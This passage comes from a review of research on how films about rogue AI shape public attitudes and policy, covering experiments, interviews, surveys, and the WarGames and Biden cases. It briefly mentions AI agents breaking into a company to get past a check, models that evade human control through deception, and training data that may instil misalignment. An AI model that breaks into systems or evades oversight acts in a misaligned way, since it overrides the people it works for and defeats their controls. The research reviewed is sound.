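
Participants then said whether they supported developing AI, funding research on it with public money, and banning it. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4, with higher scores meaning more support for AI.

Neither the pictures of film villains nor the other pictures had a clear effect by themselves. The text mattered a little. Average support was 2.59 among people who read only the hopeful statement and 2.41 among those who read only the frightening one, which mentioned the end of humanity. Neither group differed significantly from people who read no statement, whose average was 2.50.

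The pictures did matter in combination with the text. Support ranged from a high of 2.70 among people who read the hopeful statement and saw Alexa and Siri to a low of 2.22 among those who read the frightening one and saw the film villains. The low is 0.19 points below the average for everyone who read the frightening statement, so Skynet and Ultron may have made the warning somewhat more effective. The study had 16 combinations of text and picture, with about 120 people in each, so these figures are rough. Bingaman and colleagues describe the combined effect as small.

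The researchers suggest that people didn't know what to conclude from a picture alone. A photograph of Ultron might mean that AI is dangerous, or only that the article is about AI. A warning beside the photograph makes its meaning clear. The experiment tests priming, since a still picture has no story to absorb the viewer. Like Young and Carpenter's experiment, it suggests that a brief reminder of a film has very little effect on most people unless something else gives it a meaning.

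### Newer experiments and remaining gaps

Few experiments so far have shown people films or television fiction about AI. Recent studies have mostly used text or short videos made for the experiment. In *How multimodal narrative and visual representations of human-like service robots shape attitudes*, people watched videos and read short texts about humanlike service robots. Their negative attitudes toward robots fell moderately, and they felt much closer to the robots. These portrayals were sympathetic, so the result can't be used to predict how a Terminator film would affect viewers.

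*The As-If Machine* (2026) tested stories that participants wrote with an AI system, which adapted a distant policy risk to their own lives. The risk felt closer to them afterwards, whether they had started with a good or a bad opinion of AI. In the first of two studies, their attitudes were much the same as those of people who read a ready-made vignette. In the second, their attitudes shifted by roughly half a standard deviation, a moderate difference. Making a danger vivid, then, doesn't reliably change what people think about it, and a film may shake viewers without changing their opinions.

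Exposure in these experiments ranged from a phrase to one film, whereas the film counts described earlier concern decades of repeated plots. The experiments therefore can't test cultivation, the theory that repeated exposure over years shapes viewers' beliefs, which best fits the usual complaint about Hollywood. A study that finds heavy viewers are more worried can't show whether the plots made them so. The experiments also measured only answers to questions, usually given within minutes, and not actions such as buying a robot, joining a protest or voting. Jones and Paris warn that the lessons people take from a story might not last and that people don't necessarily act on them.

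Most of the participants were Americans or students, which matters particularly for research on autonomous weapons. According to *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, experiments on these weapons have relied almost entirely on Americans and often describe attacks on terrorists, which may make people more willing to approve of their use.

The main experiments also took place before chatbots were in common use. In 2020, many people probably got much of their idea of a talking computer from films, because they had few other sources. Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues ran an experiment on chatbot conversations in April 2023 partly because many people still had little or no experience with chatbots. Someone who now uses a chatbot every day may care less about HAL. But news of AI agents breaking into a company could make the old films seem more relevant than they did in 2020.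 Results from 2018 or 2020 can't show which is true.

Appel and colleagues asked about care robots, Young and Carpenter about weapons, and Bingaman and colleagues about support for AI in general. None of them asked whether a computer program might refuse an order or resist being switched off, though these are the beliefs that *2001* or *The Terminator* seems most likely to affect.

Researchers could test this by showing some people *2001*, others *Her*, and others a film without AI, then asking all of them what they would expect a real AI system to do if its owners tried to shut it down. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) surveyed participants about AI before and after they read a packet of articles, one version of which consisted of "Doomsday" pieces about severe risks to society. The same design would help in a film study because measuring people twice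 makes a small change easier to detect. Such a study would also need a third round of questions several weeks later, and more than one film of each kind, since otherwise a result might be due to HAL's voice rather than to rogue computers in general.

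## What surveys and interviews show about film and expectations of AI

Researchers have to study the effect of decades of films like *The Terminator* through surveys and long interviews, because they can't raise one group of people on such films and keep another away from them. The answers show what people think about AI and how they use films to talk about it, but are much weaker evidence of where those thoughts came from.

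### A vivid bad future and a vague good one

In the fullest recent study, *Envisioning AI futures* (2026), Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest, aged 19 to 23. They interviewed half between October 2021 and April 2022 and the rest between October 2024 and February 2025. None of the students took a technical subject or worked in IT, and only 15 said they liked science fiction. Hollywood dominates the genre in Hungary too, and no student mentioned a Hungarian work.

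Vicsek and Pinter distinguished what people can imagine from what they expect. The interviewer asked each student to describe a very negative future with AI and robots, and a positive one, without considering whether either was likely. The interviewer asked separately what the student expected. Someone may describe a robot uprising in detail and still think it will never happen.

Students easily came up with negative futures. One described a world in flames, with people running away and fighting robots, then added that this was probably from a film whose title he didn't know. In about a third of the interviews, students used a film as shorthand and trusted the interviewer to fill in the rest. One answered "Like the Matrix!" when asked for a bad future.

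Most of the positive futures were short and general, such as better schools and hospitals. When students gave details, they usually described conveniences, such as robots that wash the dishes or a house that obeys spoken commands. These futures resembled the present with less housework, whereas the bad ones had a different kind of society. Films gave students little material for good futures. Vicsek and Pinter found only a few references to hopeful films, including *Her*, which ends with the hero's AI leaving him. Some students borrowed the pleasant opening scenes of films in which things later go wrong.

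Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the AI futures **imagination gap**. They attribute it to culture, which supplies plenty of plots and characters for a machine takeover but very few for a good life with machines. More than half of the students said the negative future was easier to talk about. One suggested that a world where everyone is happy offers less drama.

The interviews document the gap well, but they don't establish its cause. Disaster may be easier to describe than contentment, even on subjects Hollywood hasn't filmed. Vicsek and Pinter didn't test this by holding the same interviews about a technology that films have ignored. Asking for a "very negative future" is also likely to prompt people to describe a film plot.

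Vicsek and Pinter worry that people who can't describe a good future with AI will only argue about what to prevent. They suggest backcasting, in which a group agrees on a future it wants and then works backward to the steps that would lead there. The experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* also complained that the usual stories distract the public from what AI can currently do. That study calls for more realistic stories, whereas Vicsek and Pinter want more utopian ones.

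### Milder versions of the plot

Most of the 60 students thought the films exaggerated, but only six called science fiction entirely unrealistic, and two called it highly realistic. The typical student believed that films exaggerate real problems, and so expected something milder than the plots. Several didn't expect machines to rule but thought that stories about machine rule raise real questions about control and dependence. Students tended to think the extreme versions were another 100 or 200 years away.

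It is sensible to tone down a film's story, but people who do this are still thinking about the problem the film presented. In July 2026, AI agents broke into a company to get past a check that didn't exist. Nobody would have predicted this by imagining a milder version of *The Terminator*.

A few students became more favorable to AI because they thought the films portrayed it so unfairly. Vicsek and Pinter add that people may dismiss a real concern because it resembles a film plot. Eden complained that skeptics of AI risk make this mistake.

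### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two rounds of interviews. In the first round, many students had never used an advanced AI system. Several had only tried assistants such as Siri, which they didn't consider real AI, so films were often their main source of ideas. By the second round, many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, and students talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. The assumption, common in the first round, that AI wouldn't produce real art for the foreseeable future had largely disappeared.

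Some students took ChatGPT's fluency as a sign that the films were partly right, while others thought that using it showed how much the films exaggerate. Experience with AI didn't close the imagination gap. Students in the second round more often based their good futures on products they already used, which kept those futures close to the present.

The two rounds involved different students, and news coverage of AI also changed between them, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of using a chatbot. Familiarity with AI may not bring approval either, and people may rely less on films yet worry just as much. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* reports that Americans' views of the field didn't improve between 2024 and 2025, even as more of them used AI.

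### How often films come to mind

Of the 60 students in Budapest, 50 mentioned science fiction unprompted. Only 15 liked the genre, so at least 35 of the other 45 must have mentioned it. Some knew the plots from internet jokes or from other people. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

Surveys produce much lower figures. *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) used focus groups and an online survey of about 1,200 Americans to study whether entertainment shapes people's beliefs about AI. Pinter, the co-author of the Budapest study, summarizes their results and many others in a Hungarian-language review, *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (2026), published under the Hungarian spelling of his name, Pintér. The table compares the Budapest result with three surveys from that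 review. Several of the researchers who tested pictures of Skynet and Ultron also worked on the national American survey.

| Who answered | What they responded to | Share who mentioned film or fiction |
|---|---|---|
| 60 students in Budapest | An interview of 30 to 60 minutes | 83% |
| 422 young Italians | The word "robot" | 15% (the word "film") |
| A national sample of Americans | A question about AI | 11% |
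| About 1,200 Americans (Nader and colleagues) | A request for one word to describe AI | 11% |

The form of the question probably explains most of the difference. A person who can give only one word may choose "computer" and still bring up HAL 9000 ten minutes into a conversation. Nearly everyone seems able to recall these films, but most people don't think of them first when AI is mentioned.

In July 2019, Kelley, Yang and colleagues asked 10,005 people in eight countries, including the United States, Brazil, India and Nigeria, where they had learned about AI (*Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, 2021). Films or television shows were a source for 40%, compared with 45% for social media and 42% for television reports. Only 13% had learned about AI by using products that contain it, though that figure is presumably much higher now.

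Films can make AI seem unreal rather than frightening. *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice* quotes a focus group member who first came across AI in Arnold Schwarzenegger's Terminator films and concluded that it belonged to a fantasy world.

Nader and colleagues found that Americans' knowledge of AI was patchy. Many respondents thought that AI could replace human workers but couldn't feel emotion. Pintér calls this a misconception, but it was a fairly reasonable view at the time. It also differs from what films usually show, since their most memorable machines have feelings. Respondents judged *Black Mirror*, a series of mostly dark stories about technology, to be the most realistic of the works they considered, at 56.9%. These answers are now old. The data file that Baker, Scott and Toprac (2021) deposited under the study's title is dated April 10, 2020,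 more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

### What people say they fear

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal sorted more than 300 works, most of them fiction, into four hopes about AI, each with a matching fear. They paired the hope of living forever with the fear of losing one's identity, a life without work with becoming superfluous, having every wish fulfilled with growing apart from other people, and holding power with facing a rebellion. With Kate Coughlan, they then asked a representative sample of people in the United Kingdom about all eight.

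According to Pintér, only two of the eight, a life without work and immortality, caused more excitement than anxiety in that 2019 survey. The hopes of fulfilled wishes and of power mostly worried people. Fear of rebellious machines can't fully explain this unease, because both hopes could come true without anyone losing control of an AI.

In a Polish survey, the most common concerns about AI resembled film plots. In May 2023, the polling company Ipsos interviewed a representative sample of 1,008 people for a report by students at SWPS University. Respondents' most common concerns were that AI could take a human form (48%), become independent of people (47%) or form close relationships with them (45%). The chatbots in the news that spring had no bodies, so the concern about human form probably did not come from experience.

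The three concerns seem to match the themes of *Ex Machina*, *The Terminator* and *Her*, but SWPS University reports no comparison between people who had seen such films and people who hadn't. The students had also analyzed science fiction films for the same report. If they used that analysis to write the answer options, films influenced the list respondents chose from.

### Whether heavy viewers are more afraid

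In 2015, Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee asked a representative sample of 1,541 Americans how much science fiction they watched and how much they feared autonomous robots and AI. About 26% reported moderate or high fear, and people who watched more science fiction were more afraid.

The relationship between viewing and fear was very weak, with a correlation of r = 0.06 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in viewing account for less than half of one percent of the variation in fear. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 52% of the heavier-viewing half of the sample would be more fearful than the typical respondent, compared with 48% of the lighter-viewing half. A difference this small can still be statistically significant in a sample this large.

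Bo, Ma'rof and Zaremohzzabieh (2024), in *The Influence of Negative Stereotypes in Science Fiction and Fantasy*, report a larger figure from Nader and colleagues' survey. People who used entertainment as a source of information about AI were 1.39 times more likely to believe that it could take their jobs. Such figures are often odds ratios, which can make a difference sound bigger than it is. If this is one, and half of the other respondents held that belief (odds of 1 to 1), then about 58% of those who used entertainment as a source held it (odds of 1.39 to 1), a difference of eight percentage points.

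In the national American survey in the table, how much science fiction people watched didn't by itself predict their support for AI. Support was higher among fans who followed technology news and lower among fans who often discussed technology with other people. The researchers questioned the same people more than once, so they could look at changes in their opinions.

In February 2024, researchers surveyed 1,015 American adults about mind uploading, which would copy a person's consciousness into a computer, and terraforming, which would make other planets habitable. Neither technology exists, and films and series often present both as dangerous, but people who watched more science fiction supported both more. Each step up a four-point viewing scale was associated with 0.31 points more support for mind uploading and 0.16 points more for terraforming, on a scale from 0 to 4. Heavier viewers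 were also slightly more likely to think that people would develop terraforming, but no more likely to expect mind uploading.

The researchers also asked about narrative transportation, or how immersed people felt in science fiction. Statistically, immersion accounted for 0.15 of the 0.16 points for terraforming. This may not mean that viewing mattered only when the story absorbed the viewer, because only people who watched at least a few times a month answered the immersion questions. Everyone else received a score of zero, so the immersion score also partly measures how often people watched.

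Following science news predicted support for both technologies more strongly than watching science fiction did. Each step up the news scale went with about 0.4 points more support for both. The news may have persuaded people, or people who enjoy science and technology may follow the news, watch the films and like the inventions.

Heavy viewers were slightly more afraid of robots, more enthusiastic about uploading their minds, and, in Young and Carpenter's experiment, more opposed to autonomous weapons. If films do cause these opinions, they make people more wary of some technologies and more enthusiastic about others.

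### Why an association is not an influence

People choose what they watch, and this alone can produce a large difference in support for AI between viewers and non-viewers. In a hypothetical population of 1,000 people, 300 are technology enthusiasts, of whom 60% watch a lot of science fiction and 70% support AI. Of the other 700, 20% watch a lot and 40% support AI. Films have no effect on opinion in this example, so within each group, heavy and light viewers support AI at the same rate.

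| | Heavy viewers | Light viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 180, of whom 126 support AI | 120, of whom 84 support AI |
| Everyone else | 140, of whom 56 support AI | 560, of whom 224 support AI |
| All | 320, of whom 182 (57%) support AI | 680, of whom 308 (45%) support AI |

A survey of these people would find support 12 percentage points higher among heavy viewers, even though no film has changed anyone's mind. The same problem could also hide a real effect. If films made people more fearful but mostly attracted enthusiasts, the two tendencies might cancel out, and viewing would seem to make no difference.

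People who have never seen films about AI make a poor comparison group for studying the films' influence. In a 2016 CBS News poll cited by Kelley and colleagues, only 19% of Americans had seen none of several AI films such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*, and those people are likely to be unusual in other ways.

Differences between countries are hard to attribute to film. Kelley and colleagues found that 33% of Canadians and 30% of Americans expressed worry when asked what feelings AI brought to mind, compared with 9% of Indians and 11% of Nigerians. They note that this is consistent with claims that Western media stories present AI as threatening. But these countries also differ in income and in the work people do, and online panels in India and Nigeria underrepresent people without good internet access.

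Researchers can instead ask people whether films have influenced them. In Budapest, eight of the 60 students said no, and seven of those eight had mentioned science fiction unprompted. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people who believe they are unaffected may still draw on the films.

Neither kind of answer proves that films shaped a person's expectations, however. A student who says that films influenced her is guessing, because she can't check what she would have thought without them. She may say so only because she has heard that films influence people. Somebody who mentions *WALL-E* when describing his fear of losing his purpose to machines may have got that fear from his father's redundancy, and may mention the film only because the interviewer will know it.

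### Frightened viewers or critical ones

Bo and colleagues take a much stronger position, concluding in a systematic review that negative portrayals in science fiction significantly increase fear of AI and hinder its acceptance. Their review has serious faults, although systematic reviews normally carry more weight than any single study because reviewers search for all the relevant research and select it by fixed rules.

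The review by Bo and colleagues counts nine studies in its abstract but eight in its results section. Its table includes a book, although the rules allowed only journal articles. The review credits the finding that 26% of Americans were fearful to a 2011 article on the ethics of robotics, whereas Pintér attributes it to Liang and Lee, who surveyed people about that fear. Bo and colleagues also cite an analysis of 292 newspaper articles about AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as evidence that media shape young adults' perceptions, but newspaper articles can't show how young adults respond to them. Their clearest evidence of fear is the correlation of 0.06. They acknowledge that most of the studies were of medium quality and that the relationship isn't straightforward, which fits the evidence better than their main conclusion does.

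Jenny Kitzinger, a British media researcher, argued against the idea that science fiction simply frightens people. For a study published in 2008, she and Emma Hughes ran 20 focus groups and 45 follow-up interviews about genetically modified crops, stem cells and nanotechnology. Participants often mentioned science fiction, but frequently as a joke, ironically or to criticize it. They used it more to illustrate a point than as a source of facts.

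Kitzinger later also interviewed scientists and policymakers, and described what she called the "sci-fi alibi". When members of the public object to a technology, its supporters can blame films instead of answering the objection. In Pintér's summary, the alibi also suggests that only scientists have a valid view of the future. This is a good reason to be careful with claims that Hollywood has frightened the public. Someone who has seen *The Terminator* may object to an autonomous weapon because it could kill the wrong people, and mentioning the film doesn't answer that objection.

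Her research has limits too. It concerned biotechnology and nanotechnology, which have no villain as famous as Skynet, and people in a focus group may joke about a film to avoid looking gullible. But the one-on-one Budapest interviews about AI largely support her findings. Most of those students also treated films as exaggerations and chose which parts to take seriously.

Vicsek and Pinter differ from her mainly in asking what future critical viewers can imagine once they have rejected the film's version. A student who dismisses the Terminator still has to come up with a good future. Many of the students who didn't believe the films could describe little more than a house with automatic lights.

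## Films in policy making and campaigns

When a president watches a film, his staff log the screening, and any order he signs afterwards has drafts and dates. These records make such cases easier to check than a student's guess about what influenced her. But people tend to embellish these stories because they make good anecdotes.

### *WarGames* and the president's question

*WarGames* has the strongest claim of any film to have changed a government's policy. In it, a teenager dials into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Kaplan (2016), in *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, reconstructs the film's influence from interviews with participants and papers in Ronald Reagan's presidential library. The film opened on June 3, 1983, and Reagan watched it at Camp David the next night. The following Wednesday, at a meeting about arms talks with his national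 security advisers and 16 members of Congress, he put down his notes and described the plot in detail. He asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. A week later Vessey told him that the problem was much worse than he thought. After a series of memos and studies, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a classified directive on computer security, fifteen months after he had asked the question.

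*The Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (1983), the White House's official log, supports the outline of this account. It lists *WarGames* on Saturday, June 4, and a meeting with congressional leaders about arms talks on Wednesday, June 8. According to an older account, the Los Angeles Times' *The Reagan Presidency* (1991), Reagan retold the plot to Democratic congressmen two days after the screening. That account doesn't mention a question to a general. The log lists no such meeting that Monday, but it lists two with members of Congress on Tuesday. The newspaper may have the wrong day, or Reagan may have told the story more than once. The log doesn't record what anyone said, so the evidence for the question to Vessey is Kaplan's research.

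Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was at the screening, attributes the same question to Nancy Reagan. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity*, he recalls that she broke the silence after the film by asking whether that could really happen. The president's doctor said yes, he had done it himself, referring to the scene in which the hero gets a payphone to work with the ring from a soda can. Lawrence Lasker, one of the film's writers, had arranged the screening through the First Lady's office. He had known the Reagans since they came to his parents' dinner parties.

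Vessey's staff could answer quickly because specialists had known about the problem for years. In 1967 the computer scientist Willis Ware had warned that once people could reach military computers over a network, outsiders could get in too. He later advised Lasker and his co-writer, who doubted that anyone could dial into the air-defense computer. Ware, who had helped design its software, told them that some officers left a line open so they could work from home on weekends.

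Reagan's question went to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Latham knew that the NSA was already breaking into Soviet and Chinese systems and assumed that others could do the same to the United States. Reagan did not know that Latham was also a friend of Ware, who had first warned of this risk. The Pentagon had neglected Ware's warning for 16 years before it reached the president through a film.

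It is harder to say how much would have happened without the film, because some of the work had begun before it opened.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 1967 | Ware warns about the security of networked computers |
| November 1977 | The Carter administration issues a directive on protecting telecommunications |
| September 1982 | A House subcommittee holds a hearing on a federal computer-crime bill |
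| June 1983 | Reagan watches *WarGames* |
| August 1983 | Officials begin rewriting the 1977 directive |
| September 1984 | Reagan signs NSDD-145 |
| October 1984 | The first federal provisions against hacking become law, as part of a larger crime bill |
| 1986 | Congress passes the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act |

The best place to look for the film's influence is the revision of the 1977 directive. A cover note dated September 7, 1983, filed with an early draft, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), records that a member of the National Security Council's staff had convened a small group for the revision. The group first met on August 29, less than three months after Reagan's question. According to the note, adding computers to the policy significantly changed its scope, and the larger role this gave the NSA was controversial.

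The timing fits Kaplan's account, but neither the note nor the draft mentions a film or a question from the president. The signed directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), gives a technical reason for covering computers: the distinction between them and telecommunications was disappearing. Officials were unlikely to cite a film in a national security directive, so its absence is only weak evidence against Kaplan's account. Most likely, Reagan's interest sped up a revision that someone would have had to make eventually and gave it more weight inside the government.

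Kaplan writes that the directive put the NSA in charge of securing every computer in the country, including those of businesses and private citizens. A later White House draft gives the agency's director wide authority over government systems but says only that officials should encourage and help private companies to protect theirs. Representative Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, objected to a classified order giving a spy agency a role in civilian life, and he got Congress to pass a law overriding the directive. MEL Magazine says the committee the directive called for was never formed, but a steering group set up by the same directive was issuing policy in October 1986.

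### *WarGames* in Congress

The popular account of the film's influence is less accurate about Congress. According to Augusta University's *That Time a Movie Drove Federal Policy* (2018), "it took no time for six new bills to be signed into law." *Attacks on computers*, a summary of the hearings written at the time at Los Alamos National Laboratory, reports that House members had introduced six bills. Any member of Congress can introduce a bill, and most bills never become law. *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984), the House Judiciary Committee's printed record of the 1982 hearing, shows that the House also had a computer-crime bill before the film came out.

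Real break-ins also gave Congress a reason to act. The 1983 hearings dealt with the 414s, a group of young computer enthusiasts from Milwaukee, named after the local area code, who had broken into several systems. *WarGames* helped members of Congress picture such break-ins. Kevin Bankston, a lawyer who specializes in technology and privacy, told MEL Magazine that committees watched clips from the film. Throwbacks, a nostalgia website, quotes congressmen calling it "a realistic representation of the automatic dialing and access capabilities of the personal computer".

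That praise applies to the hero's modem, which dials one telephone number after another until a computer answers, and not to the WOPR, the film's rogue computer. *WarGames* had the best-documented political effect of any film about a rogue program, but everything the government is known to have done after it concerned people breaking into computers. The directive protects systems from spies, criminals and terrorists, and has no rule about how much a computer may decide on its own.

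Some people claim that the film also affected automation. David Scott Lewis, the young hacker who served as a model for the hero, says that officials put more humans in the loop after Reagan saw it, but he offers no evidence. General James Hartinger, who headed the air-defense command, already supported the idea before the film came out. When the film's writers visited, he told them he liked their message about keeping people involved and complained that the Pentagon kept pressing him to speed things up by removing them.

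Weinberg rejects the suggestion that films changed Reagan's policy on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union, saying he had formed his views long before. But a writer in The Washington Times (2018) who had watched hundreds of films with Reagan calls *WarGames* the only one known to have affected his thinking. Both can be right if the film led Reagan to ask a new question without changing his opinions. *WarGames* is the one film with a plausible effect on government policy among about 366 shown at Camp David, an estimate based on the Los Angeles Times's count of 183 weekends, usually with two films each.

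### Biden and the Entity

Forty years later, President Joe Biden also watched a film about a rogue computer at Camp David. He relaxed one weekend with *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which an AI called the Entity sinks a submarine. *Biden signing new AI order*, an Associated Press report by Boak and O'Brien (2023), includes the viewing in its account of how Biden came to sign an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, watched the film with him and said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

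The remark implies that Biden was already concerned about AI, and the rest of the report explains why. His cabinet and his science advisers had each discussed AI at two meetings. He had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog and learned that software could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. In June, a month before the film reached cinemas, he had told civil society groups in San Francisco to take as long as they needed.

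Other outlets strengthened the claim within days. On November 1, Fortune (2023) wrote that the Entity had "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order. The headline of the A.V. Club's *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission* went further. Both articles relied on the Associated Press report and offered no new evidence.

The order's contents don't suggest that the film influenced it either. It required leading developers to share safety test results with the government, asked for standards, and dealt with privacy, discrimination and workers' rights. Boak and O'Brien connect its plans for labeling AI-generated material to the fake images and voices that had alarmed Biden. The closest match to the Entity is a clause in the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) that defines the most powerful models partly by their potential to evade human control through deception.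 But researchers had been writing about that danger for years, so officials didn't need the film to learn about it. If the film made an impression, it may have been through a scene in which the Entity imitates the voice of one of the hero's friends, since existing software could do this.

Agencies began carrying out the order quickly. Three months later, they reported their progress to a council of officials convened by Reed, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024). Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later signed a replacement that aimed to remove barriers to American AI development. Whatever the film contributed therefore lasted less than 15 months as official policy. By contrast, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is still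 the main federal law against hacking.

### Films as an opening line

Campaigners can also choose a film for its usefulness. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work in Hollywood, described to MEL Magazine what he calls the "WarGames effect", in which scientists help make a frightening film because they want support for dealing with the danger. Advisers on the asteroid films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* (both 1998) hoped to reduce the "giggle factor", the public's tendency to laugh at the idea that an asteroid might hit the Earth.

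Films about AI can make people more likely to laugh off its risks. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek faced this problem in April 2014, when they wrote a short article about the risks of AI for the Huffington Post. The film *Transcendence* had just opened, with Johnny Depp as a dying researcher whose mind is copied into a computer. The four began by admitting that the film made it tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction, and warned that doing so could be the worst mistake in history.

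The rest of the article doesn't depend on *Transcendence*. The four scientists argue that no law of physics prevents matter from being arranged to compute better than a human brain, and that a machine that did so could then improve its own design. They add that the effects of AI would depend in the short term on who controlled it, and in the long term on whether anyone could. The idea didn't come from the film either. Russell's textbook already discussed the danger, and Tegmark had just co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Although the film did poorly, it gave them a topical reason to publish and an audience that was thinking about AI that week.

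Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, used a film in much the same way in January 2026. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* opens with a scene from *Contact* (1997) in which an astronomer says the one question she would ask an alien civilization is how it survived its technological adolescence without destroying itself. The film has no rogue AI, and Amodei uses the scene to present AI as a test of human maturity. Later in the essay he complains that some of the loudest warnings about AI in 2023 and 2024 sounded like religion or science fiction. He evidently wants to use a film to attract an audience without seeming to have taken his argument from one.

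Campaigners have difficulty controlling which pictures journalists and editors use. The Future of Life Institute has complained that early coverage of its work always came with a picture of the Terminator. "Always" may be an exaggeration, but the institute had a reason to object. Its argument was about capable machines with badly chosen goals, whereas the Terminator was built to kill. The researchers who tested pictures of Skynet and Ultron didn't ask whether the pictures made a warning seem silly, which is the effect the institute had most reason to fear.

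### Campaigners against killer robots

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots can't easily distance itself from science fiction because of its name. A coalition of nongovernmental organizations launched the campaign in 2013, a few months after Human Rights Watch published a report subtitled *The Case against Killer Robots*. Charli Carpenter's survey experiments found that the label "killer robots" made little difference to most Americans' opinions. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (Carpenter, 2016), she also interviewed leading advocates and attended major campaign events, because scholars often asserted that popular culture affects world politics but rarely observed it happening.

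Carpenter was interested in what political scientists call constitutive effects, in which stories supply the categories people use to understand an issue. These differ from causal effects, in which a decision would have been different without the film, as people say about Reagan and *WarGames*. Someone who hears "killer robot" may imagine a single humanlike machine that decides to attack, whereas a military lawyer may think of a missile that selects its target from a list. The story can affect what they think they are voting on without changing how either of them votes. Constitutive effects are harder to test, so interviews and observation are useful.

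Campaigners sometimes welcomed the connection. In February 2014, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who coordinated the campaign, published a piece called "Robocop Hits the Right Messages", which Carpenter cites. The newly released remake of *RoboCop* suited the campaign well. In its opening scene an American military robot kills a boy who is holding a knife, and much of the plot concerns a law that keeps such machines off American streets. In May, a few days before governments met in Geneva for their first talks on the subject, Wareham argued in another piece that science fiction might become reality. Journalists were less restrained. The Economist asked "Terminator or Robocop?", and a Wall Street Journal blog announced "Judgment Day" for killer robots at the United Nations.

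At other times campaigners distinguished the weapons from film robots. In 2018 Wareham told the Guardian that they were talking about conventional weapons with autonomy, not walking, talking Terminators about to take over the world. Their main demand, that humans keep meaningful control over the use of force, doesn't depend on a machine having a will of its own. Diplomats in Geneva also avoid the campaign's name for the weapons and call them "lethal autonomous weapons systems".

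The two approaches are compatible. A film and a memorable name can attract reporters to a press conference, but a diplomat who thinks the problem is the Terminator can reply that nobody is building one. Opponents of a ban can also use the films to suggest that its supporters are confused, another example of Jenny Kitzinger's "sci-fi alibi".

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute and Stuart Russell tried to avoid this difficulty by making their own film, *Slaughterbots*. It lasts under eight minutes and shows swarms of tiny drones that use facial recognition to find and kill particular people. The drones have no wishes and never disobey, so the film is frightening without showing a machine rebellion. Campaigners showed it to diplomats in Geneva, and it spread widely online. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who had worked on autonomous weapons policy, objected that it ignored the defenses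 governments would develop and was a poor guide to the real risk. Russell and his colleagues published a reply. The dispute was about drones and defenses, which was closer to the subject than an argument about the Terminator would have been.

### Whether rogue AI distracts from present harms

Some critics worry that stories about rogue AI draw attention away from harm that ordinary systems already do. Isabella Hermann argued that films distract from problems such as biased policing software. In March 2023, after the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, Timnit Gebru and three colleagues raised the same objection about public debate. They replied that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and neglected existing ones, such as exploitation of workers and concentration of power in a few companies.

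Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the idea in a 2025 study, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Some participants read news headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read headlines about its immediate effects on society or its benefits. If people had only a fixed amount of worry, those who read about catastrophe should have become less concerned about bias or misinformation.

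The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but left their concern about immediate harms as high as before. Participants in every group were also much more worried about the immediate harms. This makes the result more convincing, because their concern had plenty of room to fall and the sample was large enough that even a fairly small drop would probably have shown up.

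The experiments used headlines, which, unlike films, claim to report on the real world and take seconds to read. Someone who has spent two hours watching Skynet might be more absorbed, but also more inclined to dismiss the whole subject as fiction. The study is therefore evidence against the distraction charge for news. It also makes the charge less plausible for films, but did not test it there.

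The survey also measured only what individuals worry about, so it can't show how institutions divide their time and money. Critics such as Gebru are at least as concerned with that division as with public opinion. A person can worry about superintelligence and facial recognition at once, but a parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on the first has less time for the second. Research grants and newspaper space are limited in the same way.

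Biden's order is one example of a policy that addressed both concerns. Boak and O'Brien report that labor and civil rights groups pressed the White House to address existing harms, and the order covered discrimination and workers as well as tests of the most powerful models. But Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former official who helped draft the administration's principles for AI, said that AI in law enforcement was still one of the hardest problems inside the government. Facial recognition had already contributed to mistaken arrests.

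## Fiction about AI as training data for AI

Language models learn from much of what people have written about AI, including retellings of HAL's breakdown and Skynet's attack. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, considered the hypothesis that text describing badly behaved AI makes models trained on it behave badly, which he called **self-fulfilling misalignment**.

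### How a description could turn into behavior

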